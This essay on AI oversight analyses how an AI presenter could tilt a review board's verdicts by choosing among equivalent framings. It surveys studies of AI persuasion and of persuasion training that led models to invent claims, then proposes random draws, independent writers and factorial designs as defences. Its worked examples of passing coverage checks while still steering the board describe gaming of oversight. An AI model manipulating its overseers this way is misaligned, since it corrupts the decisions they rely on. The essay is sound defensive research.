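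In a pool like the one with 32 framings, a coverage rule works well. Suppose the organisation requires every set to include both versions of the outcome wording and both comparison points. A set then passes the check only if each of its framings combines one favourable version with one unfavourable version, which gives ratings near 46 and 44. These sets always lean by less than 1 point. But the organisation would not learn from such a pass that the board's rating can fall to 38 or rise to 52.

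The organisation could go further and require one framing for each of the four combinations of outcome wording and comparison point. Ignoring the three minor dimensions, these framings would get ratings of 52, 46, 44 and 38, and would fail the check. But a real writer can vary a framing in more ways than five dimensions with two versions each allow. Suppose unlisted details of phrasing add a further shift with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the presenter can predict it perfectly.

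If the presenter writes 100 drafts of the least favourable combination, the best of them should gain about 7.5 points from its phrasing, for a rating of 45.5. The presenter can choose drafts of the other three combinations with ratings of 50.5. The spread is exactly 5, so the set passes the check, but its average of 49.25 is just short of approval. With 1,000 drafts of each combination, the lowest rating rises to about 47.7 and the other three to about 52.7. The average is now above 51, so the board approves. The presenter has moved the verdict by about 6 points, even though the set includes every combination of the two relevant dimensions.

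## Whether AI systems can predict which framings move people

Both ways of steering the flood-gate board depend on predicting how its members will react, either to each framing or to a few relevant dimensions. Experiments show that AI systems can change people's beliefs and choices and roughly estimate some of their reactions. There is much less evidence about the narrower skill of ranking descriptions of the same facts by how much they move people.

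### Estimating what a reader will believe

The most direct work is *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), which considers a sender who wants a receiver to act in a certain way. The receiver doesn't know the true state of the world, and each framing c leads them to a belief μ_c, which assigns a probability to each possible state. They then take the action that looks best given that belief. The paper calls the function from framings to beliefs a belief oracle, and doesn't assume that the receiver reacts rationally to the wording.

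They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a rough substitute for this function. The model estimated how a given reader would react to a text and searched for texts that would serve the sender better. In the first of two case studies, the sender is an estate agent who describes himself and recommends houses to buyers. One fictional buyer is a single man who loves the outdoors, and the other is a mother of three who wants a suburban house near good schools. The agent gains most by selling expensive houses.

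| Description of the agent | Agent's expected payoff, single buyer | Agent's expected payoff, family buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| His standard profile | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| The best description the model found | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Upper limit, if wording could produce any belief | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The tailored descriptions come close to the upper limit, but these payoffs depend on beliefs that the language model itself estimated. In the second case study, the model wrote a slogan and product text for an outdoor clothing brand, leaving out much of the technical detail in the original. The model again judged the result itself.

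Only the estate agent's descriptions went to human readers. Fifty Americans read a buyer's profile and one of the agent's descriptions, then estimated the probability this buyer would assign to each of four kinds of house. With the tailored description, they gave a higher probability to a good, cheap house and a lower one to a bad, expensive house, as the model had predicted. But the changes were smaller than the model's, and people's answers varied more. Dütting and colleagues conclude that language models can capture broad trends in human responses but may be more confident and extreme than people.

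The test was small, and participants guessed what a fictional buyer would think. It did not measure whether the descriptions changed the participants' own beliefs or purchases. It compared only two descriptions per buyer, so it doesn't show whether the model could rank a hundred. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and current systems may well predict people better.

The descriptions weren't equivalent framings, either. The version for the single buyer stressed the agent's hiking and left out his children and his membership of a home owners' association. In the version for the family, he had spent eight years helping families find homes in Boston's suburbs, but his profile lists only eight years as a realtor. Both versions would fail the derivability test, so the experiment mixes the effect of wording with the effect of adding and dropping facts.

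### Why computational hardness gives little protection

Dütting and colleagues also prove that, even with a perfect belief oracle, choosing the best framing is NP-hard when the sender's rule for making recommendations is fixed and framings can produce a continuous range of beliefs. This means that a fast general method for solving the problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. Getting within any chosen distance of the optimum is also NP-hard.

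The difficulty in that proof grows with the number of possible states of the world. It doesn't apply to a presenter with a list of finished drafts, as Dütting and colleagues point out, because the presenter can evaluate each draft in turn. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four framings from 100, and a computer could score them all quickly. A presenter that has ranked the framings by predicted rating needs to check only 97 sets, because the best set that satisfies the tolerance always consists of four consecutive framings in the ranking.

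The problem also becomes easier if the sender can choose its recommendation rule along with the framing. If wording could produce any belief, and the sender cared only about what the receiver does, a computer could find the exact optimum efficiently. A presenter that wants approval regardless of the facts has such preferences, but no real presenter can make a board believe anything it likes.

Errors in prediction may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. In one of the paper's examples, a judge thinks a defendant has a 33 percent chance of being guilty. Suppose the prosecutor always recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and does so half the time when the defendant is innocent. (The paper's text swaps the two cases, but its figures fit this version.) After a recommendation to convict, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 49.6 percent and acquits. If a framing had raised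 the judge's initial belief to exactly one-third, the same recommendation would have brought it to exactly 50 percent. The paper assumes that the judge settles ties in the prosecutor's favour, so the prosecutor would then win about two-thirds of the time instead of never.

The flood-gate board has the same kind of threshold at a rating of 50. Near that threshold, a small shift in the rating can change the outcome, so a small prediction error can lose the presenter the approval it expected. A presenter with imperfect predictions would therefore aim well above 50 if its pool allowed that.

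*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) gives a second hardness result, about choosing which facts to present. The problem is to decide whether some subset of a list of facts would raise a listener's belief in a claim above a given threshold. Wojtowicz proves that this is NP-complete, so a proposed subset is easy to check but, in general, hard to find. Intuitively, the search is hard because each added fact can change what all the others imply. He suggests that this difficulty helps explain why people accept arguments from others that they could have worked out themselves from public information.

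The published proof has a gap. It converts exact cover, a known hard problem, into a persuasion problem. Exact cover requires choosing sets that together contain every item, with no two sets overlapping. The proof checks only the weaker condition that no item belongs to all the chosen sets. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} satisfy this condition, although every pair overlaps. The theorem can still be proved by starting from set cover, another hard problem that allows overlaps but limits the number of sets, and by using a belief threshold below complete certainty.

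Even if the proof is sound, the theorem offers an overseer little reassurance. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and real cases can be small or simple. The three flood-gate facts have only eight subsets, and 20 facts would have about a million. Wojtowicz describes an easy case in which each fact is a random draw from a bell curve and the claim is about the curve's average. The persuader can report the most favourable draws, much as the presenter shows the four framings with the highest predicted ratings.

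A presenter also doesn't need the best possible framing, only one that gets the request past 50. The closed fact sheet already stops it from choosing a subset of facts, so the difficulty of that choice doesn't make rewording harder.

### Learning from people's past decisions

Researchers were using models of human choice to influence people before language models were widely available. By 2020, one team had trained artificial opponents on neural-network models fitted to people's choices. In three laboratory tasks, including a social one, these opponents pushed people's choices towards patterns the researchers had picked.

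Li and Yin applied a similar idea to AI advice in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Participants made yes-or-no judgements with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation of how much each feature contributed to it. Li and Yin trained models to predict these judgements from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They then altered the explanations but not the recommendations, aiming to make people's decisions less fair to a particular group in one experiment and more accurate in another.

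| Task | People in the training data | Accuracy on unseen decisions | Explanations altered to make decisions less fair | Explanations altered to make decisions more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | 78 | 0.74 | Less fair | More accurate |
| Judge whether a defendant will reoffend | 80 | 0.79 | Less fair | More accurate |
| Judge whether a text is biased | 72 | 0.65 | Less fair | More accurate |
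| Judge whether a text is toxic | 42 | 0.76 | Weak evidence of an effect | No detectable change |

Li and Yin measured fairness by the gap between two groups in false positive or false negative rates, and the evidence for each task came from only one of these measures. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because a rule that always predicted agreement with the AI might score well above half. Still, the predictions were good enough to move a group's average decisions in the intended direction, and the flood-gate board acts on a panel's average rating.

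Participants gave little sign of noticing that the explanations had been altered. Their ratings of how useful, clear or transparent the explanations were didn't differ detectably from other people's ratings of unaltered ones. The toxicity task was a partial exception, because participants reported less trust in the AI than people who saw one of the two standard types of explanation. Li and Yin inferred from these ratings that people generally noticed nothing abnormal, but the survey didn't ask whether an explanation looked tampered with, so the study gives no detection rate.

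The altered explanations gave different accounts of why the AI had made a recommendation, so they weren't equivalent framings. The amount of data is still relevant, though. Each participant made 15 decisions, which gave Li and Yin between 630 and 1,200 decisions per task to train on. If each member of an eight-person board rated three requests a week under four framings each, the board would produce 1,200 ratings in about 13 weeks. A presenter with access to those ratings could learn how this board reacts, although ratings of varied requests may be harder to predict than repeated judgements of one kind.

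### Persuasion in conversation

Two large studies from 2026 measured how far newer systems can move people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team came largely from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first experiment, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved ratings about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. That was 8.2 points more than ordinary people managed and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and had paid time to research them.

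The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typical length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to how much information the AI could supply. For the flood-gate board, a closed fact sheet and a length limit would remove much of that advantage. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved ratings by 9.7 points. The experiment can't show how much of the AI's effect would remain if it could use only facts the reader already had.

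In a further experiment that measured behaviour, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Knowing about the issue gave people only modest protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable ones.

The other study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to the model about a policy, an investment or a health supplement. A control group read cards that also argued for one side.

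The model's effects were clearest in finance, where talking to it made people more likely than the card readers to strengthen their view, to change sides and to put bonus money behind their choice. On public policy it also had stronger effects than the cards on most measures. The health results were weaker, and in one condition people who talked to the model were less likely than the card readers to strengthen their view. Results also differed between countries, most often between India and the other two. A presenter that had learned which framings move American investors might therefore be poor at predicting which ones would move a flood-gate board.

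Misleading explanations can also be hard to recognise. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that participants reported almost the same trust in an AI system whether its explanations were misleading or sound.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies had an AI system choose a whole set of equivalent framings and then ran an invariance check on that set. They also did not separate wording from facts in the way the check requires. The conversations let the AI introduce new information, the estate agent's descriptions added and dropped facts, and the altered explanations changed the reasons people saw.

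A direct test would start with a closed fact sheet and about 100 framings that had passed the derivability test. The AI would predict the average rating for each framing, and separate groups of people would then rate them. With 20 readers per framing, the experiment would need about 2,000 ratings. Random variation between readers would make the AI's predictions look less accurate than they were. If individual ratings of each framing had a standard deviation of 15 points and the true shifts had a standard deviation of 5 points, a real correlation of 0.8 between predictions and shifts would appear as about 0.66.

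Until someone runs such a test, nobody knows where a real presenter would fall between random choice and the perfect prediction that yields the largest lean. A presenter may well succeed at the cruder task of guessing which version of a dimension people prefer, because language models are trained on decades of published research on gains, losses and reference points. If it guessed each of the board's two main preferences correctly four times in five, it would get both right, and so win approval in the five-dimension example, 64 percent of the time. But published findings can mislead about a particular board, as in the medical trial, where reporting survival made treatments look worse.

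### Ability and inclination

A system that can predict which framings persuade people may never use that ability to steer them. Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. In one condition, they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the goal but didn't ask for these techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone.

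In the public-policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's responses contained at least one of the techniques when the instructions asked for them, and 8.8 percent did when the instructions gave only the goal. The lower figure suggests some inclination to manipulate without a direct request, but the model had still been told to persuade people. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a presenter would use these techniques if an organisation asked it for a fair description.

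More manipulation wasn't reliably more successful. On public policy, the two conditions differed greatly in technique but had no detectable difference in their effects on people. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, and disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt or fear when someone was already resisting.

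The flood-gate board therefore can't judge its presenter by looking for manipulative language. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques such as false promises and false urgency, none of which appears in "the city stays dry in 92 of 100 severe storms". A presenter could score zero on such a measure and still choose every framing for its effect on the rating.

### Training that selects framings without intent

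A presenter can also come to favour persuasive framings without predicting anyone's reaction. Suppose a system frames results in terms of successes in half its proposals and in terms of failures in the other half. Overseers approve 55 percent of the proposals with the success framing and 45 percent of those with the failure framing. If each round of training adjusts each framing's share of proposals in proportion to its approval rate, the system will use the success framing 88 percent of the time after 10 rounds and 98 percent after 20. Real training is messier, but any method that rewards approval will tend to favour the framing that overseers approve more often.

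The system doesn't need to aim for approval or understand the people who give it, because the record of approvals already shows which wordings worked. A presenter based on that record would keep a relevant dimension fixed in every framing it wrote, much like a presenter that aimed for approval and knew the board's preferences.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that rewarding persuasion changes how a system persuades. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which makes the setup unusually similar to a closed fact sheet. Another language model played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward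 depended only on how far that probability rose.

With a juror who started at 10 percent, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 in one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 in another. The number of different misaligned strategies per case, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change its belief, rose by more than 25 percent. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in house sales and nutrition advice, two settings that weren't part of their training.

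Honest methods could also work, since logical appeals were among the strategies associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Wei and colleagues point out that the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could favour whichever effective methods were easiest for the model to discover.

Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, the models accepted some as genuine evidence. Versions from later in training were worse at recognising that the same claims were false. An organisation that asked such a presenter whether its descriptions were fair could therefore get an unintentionally wrong answer.

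Because the juror was a language model, the size of these effects may not carry over to people, who might find pressure to update their beliefs irritating. The study does show that rewarding a system for changing a verdict can alter its methods without anyone asking for that. It doesn't show that training would produce lopsided sets of equivalent framings, because it concerns strategies and invented claims.

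Wei and colleagues achieved a better balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and penalties for misaligned strategies than by using any of these measures alone. But penalties only work on what can be detected, and their method finds invented claims by comparing each claim with the evidence list, much like the first step of the derivability test. It would find nothing to penalise in a presenter that always counted dry storms and never floods, because all its claims would follow from the fact sheet.

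## Taking the choice of framings away from the presenter

A presenter may not know whether its own descriptions are fair, so the organisation behind the flood-gate board has to limit how much the presenter's choice of framings can sway the board's verdicts. The weakest remedy is to let the presenter choose freely and rely on the board to notice any slant. Stronger remedies are to restrict the presenter's options, pick the framings by lottery, or set them according to a planned design.

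### Scepticism about what the presenter left out

A sceptical board would assume that the presenter left out any framing that would have hurt its case. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how such suspicion can force people to disclose everything. Suppose a seller knows that a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, and can prove the number or stay silent, but can't lie. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by disclosing. Only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 would then stay silent. Their average is 2, so those with a 3 would disclose too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with buyers assuming that a silent seller's product is a 1.

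The argument assumes that buyers know the seller has something to disclose. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) contrasts the argument with a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, in which the sender may have no evidence. A silent sender may then have nothing to disclose, and the less likely senders are to have evidence, the more bad news they can hide.

The flood-gate board knows even less, since it can't tell how many framings the presenter wrote or which dimensions the presenter tried. Leaving out framings isn't suspicious in itself, because an honest presenter with 100 framings and room for four also leaves out 96. Even if the board knew it was reading the top four, it could conclude only that the others would get 54.0 or less, the lowest of its four ratings. That is consistent with a pool average of either 52 or 45.

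People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. The 2018 version of the paper covers 324 people who played 45 rounds each. Some learned the true number after every round, and others got no feedback.

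| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 2 who reported it | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders with a 3 who reported it | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders with a 5 who reported it | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender said nothing | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender said nothing | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
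| Average overestimate in the last 15 rounds | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it. Without feedback, more than half of those with a 2 kept quiet, which benefited them because receivers guessed too high. Feedback after every round almost eliminated the overestimate by the end. Receivers still lost about the same percentage of their possible earnings when the stakes were ten times higher, and a summary of how often senders had reported each number didn't significantly change the guesses that followed.

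The flood-gate board would get equivalent feedback if it learned, after each request, how it would have rated the framings the presenter left out. An organisation that collects those ratings no longer has to rely on scepticism.

More complicated disclosures don't make people warier either. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders who could disclose two attributes expected that disclosing only one would make receivers more suspicious, but it didn't.

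*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest laboratory parallel to a large pool of framings, because its senders often had more evidence than they could show. A computer drew lettered balls from a red or a yellow urn. The most favourable letter, A, was on 45 percent of the balls in the red urn and 10 percent of those in the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn and the drawn balls, and earned more when the receiver believed more strongly that the urn was red.

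When the sender had only one ball, an A, receivers put the probability of red at 82 percent on average, which is correct. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, receivers put the probability at 64 percent. But 50 balls from either urn will almost always include an A, so if every sender showed the best ball, the right answer would be about 50 percent. The actual senders' choices were a little more informative, because some senders were reluctant to show misleading evidence. Even so, receivers' guesses in the 50-ball condition were about 10 points too high on average.

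These receivers knew how many balls the sender had. An organisation could give its board similar information by logging every draft the presenter writes, though a presenter might weigh alternatives without writing them down. The experiment suggests that a board with this information would discount the ratings, but by too little.

### Limiting what the presenter may choose

The organisation can also make rules about what the presenter shows. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study someone who can prove only part of what they know. They find that, in some circumstances, limiting that person's choice of what to disclose makes disclosures more informative and decisions better.

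In an invented example, a manufacturer has run ten tests on a device and reports one of them to a buyer. A good device passes each test with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and the buyer thinks the two equally likely. If a rule requires the manufacturer to report the third test, a pass raises the probability that the device is good to 70 percent. But a bad device passes at least one of the ten tests 97 percent of the time, so if the manufacturer can choose which test to report, a reported pass raises the probability only to 51 percent.

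The qualification "under certain circumstances" matters because some discretion can help. Suppose instead that a good device passes half its tests and a bad one passes one in ten. A buyer who accepts after a pass and refuses after a failure will be right 70 percent of the time if a rule picks the test, 78 percent if the manufacturer reports the better of two tests, and 67 percent if it reports the best of ten. Choosing between two tests raises the reported pass rate of good devices more than that of bad ones. With ten tests, most bad devices also pass at least one.

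Farina and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall. They measured the correlation between the urn's actual colour and the judgement an ideal receiver would have made from what senders showed. When senders could show three balls, the correlation was 0.73 if they had three to choose from, 0.82 if they had ten and 0.39 if they had 50. A presenter that can write a thousand drafts probably resembles the sender with 50 balls.

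Requiring more framings would do little against such a presenter. Letting senders show three balls instead of one raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.82 when they had ten balls to choose from, but only from 0.38 to 0.39 when they had 50. Requiring senders to fill every place would do nothing, since those with many balls already showed as many as they could.

For the flood gates, a more useful limit is a list of dimensions that every set must cover, like the earlier rule requiring both outcome wordings and both comparison points. Farina and colleagues point out that a direct ban on selection would be hard to enforce, because proving selection takes an audit of how the sender chose or a statistical pattern over many cases. A required list is easier to enforce because anyone can read the set and see whether it complies.

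The list works only if it includes the dimensions that affect this board's verdicts, so it has to come from tests on similar people and not from the presenter's advice. The presenter also still controls everything that isn't on the list. In the earlier example with a thousand drafts of each combination, that was enough to win approval.

The organisation can close much of that gap by writing the sentences itself, as templates. With "The city stays dry in __ of 100 severe storms, against __ under present operation", the presenter fills in only the figures. The person who writes a template may also favour one side, but can't tailor the wording to requests that nobody has made yet. Templates suit routine requests better than unusual ones, where the facts may not fit the blanks.

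### Drawing the framings at random

Choosing framings by lottery does not require anyone to know which dimensions matter. In the pool of 100 framings, the shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, so the average shift of a random four has a standard deviation of 5/√4, or 2.5. Lifting the board's rating from 45 to 50 would take a draw two standard deviations above average, which happens about 2 percent of the time. With sixteen framings, the standard deviation falls to 1.25, and the chance of a 5-point lift falls below 1 in 30,000.

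The lottery works about as well in the pool of 32 combinations. A set in which all four framings have the favourable outcome wording and the favourable comparison point comes up about once in 500 draws. Some mixed sets also average 50 or more, so the total chance of an undeserved approval is again about 2 percent.

Di Tillio and colleagues found that selected evidence can be more precise than randomly drawn evidence. A random draw loses that extra precision, but the organisation doesn't have to guess how skilled the presenter is or how many drafts it discarded.

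All of this assumes a single draw. A presenter that could predict the ratings and redraw until it got a winning set would have about an even chance of success within 30 draws of four framings, and a 90 percent chance within 100. Larger sets only slow it down. With sixteen framings it would need more than 20,000 draws for an even chance, which a computer can make in seconds. Letting the presenter pick the starting number of a random-number generator has the same effect as letting it redraw.

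The organisation can prevent redraws by committing itself before the draw:

1. Close the pool. Run the derivability test on every framing, number those that pass, and leave a copy with someone outside the project.
2. Write down how many framings the board will rate and how a random number will determine which ones.
3. Take the random number from a source that nobody could have predicted when the pool closed, such as dice that board members roll or a later public lottery.
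4. Draw once, and report the board's rating of every framing that comes up.

The random number should be drawn only after the framings have been listed and tested. A presenter that knew the number beforehand could put its best framings in the positions that number would select. Testing the framings before the draw also prevents anyone from rejecting an unwelcome framing afterwards as too clumsy to use, which would amount to a redraw. These rules should bind the organisation's staff as well as the presenter, since staff may also want the request to go through.

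### Who writes the pool

Drawing framings at random doesn't remove the presenter's influence if the presenter chooses the pool. Suppose it writes 1,000 drafts and submits the 100 with the highest predicted ratings. If its predictions are perfect, those 100 would have an average rating of about 53.8, and even the lowest would get about 51. Every possible draw then leads to approval, and most draws would also pass the original check because the expected spread in ratings is only about 4 points.

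Adding independent framings is only a partial fix. If the presenter supplies half the pool in this way and neutral writers the other half, the pool average is about 49.4, and the board would still approve after about four in ten draws.

The presenter should therefore write none of the framings. The organisation could instead get them from people with no stake in the request, several language models from different developers, or a rival that wants the opposite verdict. Several copies of one model would be a poor choice, since they may share a habit, as the Codex agents did.

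Instead of collecting a hundred framings, the organisation can ask for exactly as many as the board will rate, each from a different writer who hasn't seen the others. If it picks the writers by lottery from a larger group, their framings are a random sample of what writers in that group would produce. The organisation should choose the group before it knows anything about the request.

### Replacing the spread rule

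The old acceptance rule doesn't suit random framings, because it would send about nine in ten sets from the 100-framing pool to a hearing. The organisation should use the ratings to estimate the pool average and state how uncertain the estimate is. If n random framings get an average rating of a, with a standard deviation of s, a 95 percent interval for the pool average is

a ± t × s/√n.

The multiplier t comes from a standard statistical table and gets smaller as n grows. With s = 5 and an average rating of 45, the intervals are:

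| Framings | Standard deviation of the lean | 95 percent interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 37.0 to 53.0 | Undecided |
| 8 | 1.8 | 40.8 to 49.2 | Refuse |
| 16 | 1.25 | 42.3 to 47.7 | Refuse |

The board approves if the whole interval is at or above 50 and refuses if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the board hasn't decided and can rate more framings, but only up to a number set in advance in the plan. Stopping as soon as the average looks favourable would be another way of redrawing.

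This rule allows framings to disagree, so the organisation should report the standard deviation beside the average. If the pool averages 56 with a standard deviation of 10, about 27 percent of its framings would have led to a refusal. The average can be precise enough for approval even when the verdict depends heavily on the wording.

### Factorial designs

A lottery balances favourable and unfavourable wordings only on average over many draws. A factorial design, which combines the versions of several dimensions in a planned way, balances the listed dimensions in every set of framings. The 32 combinations of the five flood-gate dimensions form a full factorial design. Each version of a dimension appears in 16 of the 32 framings, so the effects cancel and the ratings average exactly 45.

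Smaller sets can do the same if the effects simply add together. Eight framings are enough to use each version of every dimension four times. Two are enough if the second switches every dimension of the first. For example, the most favourable framing gets 52.6 and its opposite gets 37.4, so the average is 45.

Averaging a framing with its mirror image fails to cancel framing effects when dimensions interact, as name and format did in an earlier example. "System A" in a list and its mirror image, "the Northgate controller" in a paragraph, each gained 3 points, so their average is 3 points too high. Including all four combinations of name and format would cancel the error and reveal the interaction.

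Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Beyond Accuracy* to study AI systems that audit the recommendations of other AI systems. They tested every combination of five auditing models, 19 tasks, correct and flawed recommendations, four levels of detail in the account of how the recommendation came about, and evidence with or without labels naming the option it described. They ran each combination three times, which produced 4,560 judgements. Labelling the evidence reduced wrongful rejections of correct recommendations. Because they tested each level of detail with both kinds of evidence, they could also show that in three of the five models, wrongful rejections became more common as the account grew more detailed, whether or not the evidence had labels.

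To avoid carry-over, each person in a factorial test should rate only one framing. The test can still need fewer people than four separate panels, which needed about 150 each to make the spread between them reliable. This is because it reuses every rating for each dimension, comparing one half of the readers with the other half. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 280 people spread over the 32 framings give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the two versions of any one dimension.

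An eight-member board can't run this test on itself, so the organisation needs outside readers and has to assume that they react to wording as the board does. The design also balances only the details on its list, so the organisation should still draw the writers by lottery.

### Positive controls

If the ratings barely change across a well-designed set of framings, the wording may not matter to these readers. The test may also have been too weak to detect an effect, because there were too few people, or they weren't paying attention, or they repeated earlier answers. A positive control, a contrast already known to change similar people's ratings, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the control produces its usual gap, the stable ratings are some evidence that the wording doesn't matter. If it doesn't, the organisation should treat the test as void, not as a pass.

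Each of Chen and colleagues' flawed recommendations broke one of the user's stated requirements, and the evidence of this was always visible. The auditing models rejected more than 99 percent of these recommendations, nearly always for the right reason, so they were evidently reading the evidence.

A control should produce a gap about as large as the one the organisation is worried about. Two groups of 15 people would usually reveal a 50-point gap like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, but would be far too small to reveal a 5-point difference in ratings. Another drawback of the disease problem is that many educated people recognise it. A better control would be an old request with two versions that outside readers had rated about 5 points apart. It should look like any other request, so that neither the board nor the presenter treats it differently.

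The organisation also needs to compare two versions that should get the same rating, such as two trivially different paraphrases of the same framing. The gap between their ratings shows how much of the variation is noise.

### Testing a referendum question

British referendums offer a precedent for taking control of wording away from an interested party. The UK Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, assesses how easy a proposed referendum question is to understand. In May 2015 the government introduced a bill for a referendum with a yes-or-no question on whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union.

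The Commission tested the question on members of the public and consulted campaigners and language specialists. It was concerned that the question named only one of the two outcomes, which voters could see as favouring the status quo. In September it recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing the yes and no answers with "remain" and "leave". Parliament adopted the change, and voters saw that version in 2016.

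The government proposed the question, but before anyone voted, a separate body tested it on the kind of people who would answer it. The flood-gate organisation could divide the work in the same way. The precedent is weaker as evidence about measurement, because the Commission's research mainly explored how people understood the question and didn't estimate how many votes each wording would move. It also produced one balanced wording for everyone, whereas the invariance check compares several. The research took about three months, which is practical for a single referendum but too slow for a board with three requests a week.

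### AI readers as a screen

Language models can rate thousands of framings overnight, so having them go first would save people's time, but presentation changes the models' judgements too. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models two-way choices in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal roles. They then rewrote the scenarios to stress certain values, or rewrote the options to stress short- or long-term outcomes or to make the consequences more vivid. On average, the rewriting reversed 28.6 percent of the models' decisions.

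Part of this was noise, since plain paraphrases of the scenarios reversed between 18 and 22 percent of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 36 to 47 percent for the versions that stressed values. Vivid wording reversed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. These figures come from three small open-weight models, though Hwang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger and closed ones. The simple fixes they tried, including changes to the instructions, made the models more sensitive to framing.

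The 28.6 percent figure probably overstates the effect that equivalent framings would have. In one illustration, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim of harm and would fail the derivability test. The rewrites that stressed values were also written to favour the option the model had first rejected.

Some models are much more easily swayed than others. With unlabelled evidence, Chen and colleagues found that the most elaborate account raised wrongful rejections from 58 to 96 percent in Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent in two Claude models. The Qwen model's reported confidence gave no warning of these errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. Wrongful rejections also use up the time the screen was meant to save, because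 people have to review the rejected work.

AI ratings therefore can't replace the board's, but they can help spread a random draw more evenly. Suppose AI readers rank the pool of 100, and the organisation divides the ranking into quarters and draws one framing at random from each. The average of the board's four ratings is still an unbiased estimate of the pool average, even if the AI ranking is worthless. If the AI ratings correlate at 0.8 with the board's, the standard deviation of the lean falls from 2.5 to about 1.7. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 2.2.

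Letting AI readers remove framings from the pool or declare a dimension irrelevant would be unsafe, because they might miss a contrast that changes people's verdicts, and a presenter built on the same model could predict what they would miss. An AI rating that changes with the wording is still a useful hint about which contrasts to test on people.

### The cost in overseer time

Suppose it takes five minutes to read and rate one framing. The total time then depends mainly on how many ratings each arrangement needs. The lean figures below assume that a framing moves every reader by the same amount.

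| Arrangement | Ratings | Total reading time | Standard deviation of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight members rate the same random four | 32 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 2.5 |
| All eight members rate the same random sixteen | 128 | 10 hours 40 minutes | 1.25 |
| Each member rates a different random framing | 8 | 40 minutes | 1.8 |
| 280 outside readers each rate one of 32 combinations | 280 | 23 hours 20 minutes | Near zero for the listed dimensions |

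At three requests a week, sixteen framings per request would take each member four hours a week. Members would probably start to skim or repeat themselves long before that, which would undo much of the gain in precision.

Giving each member a different random framing takes a quarter of the time of the original four-framing check and rules out carry-over, because nobody rates the request twice. It does less well if members react differently to the same words. If shared and personal reactions have standard deviations of 3 and 8 points, as in the earlier panel example, the lean has a standard deviation of about 3.0, compared with 2.1 when all eight members rate the same four framings.

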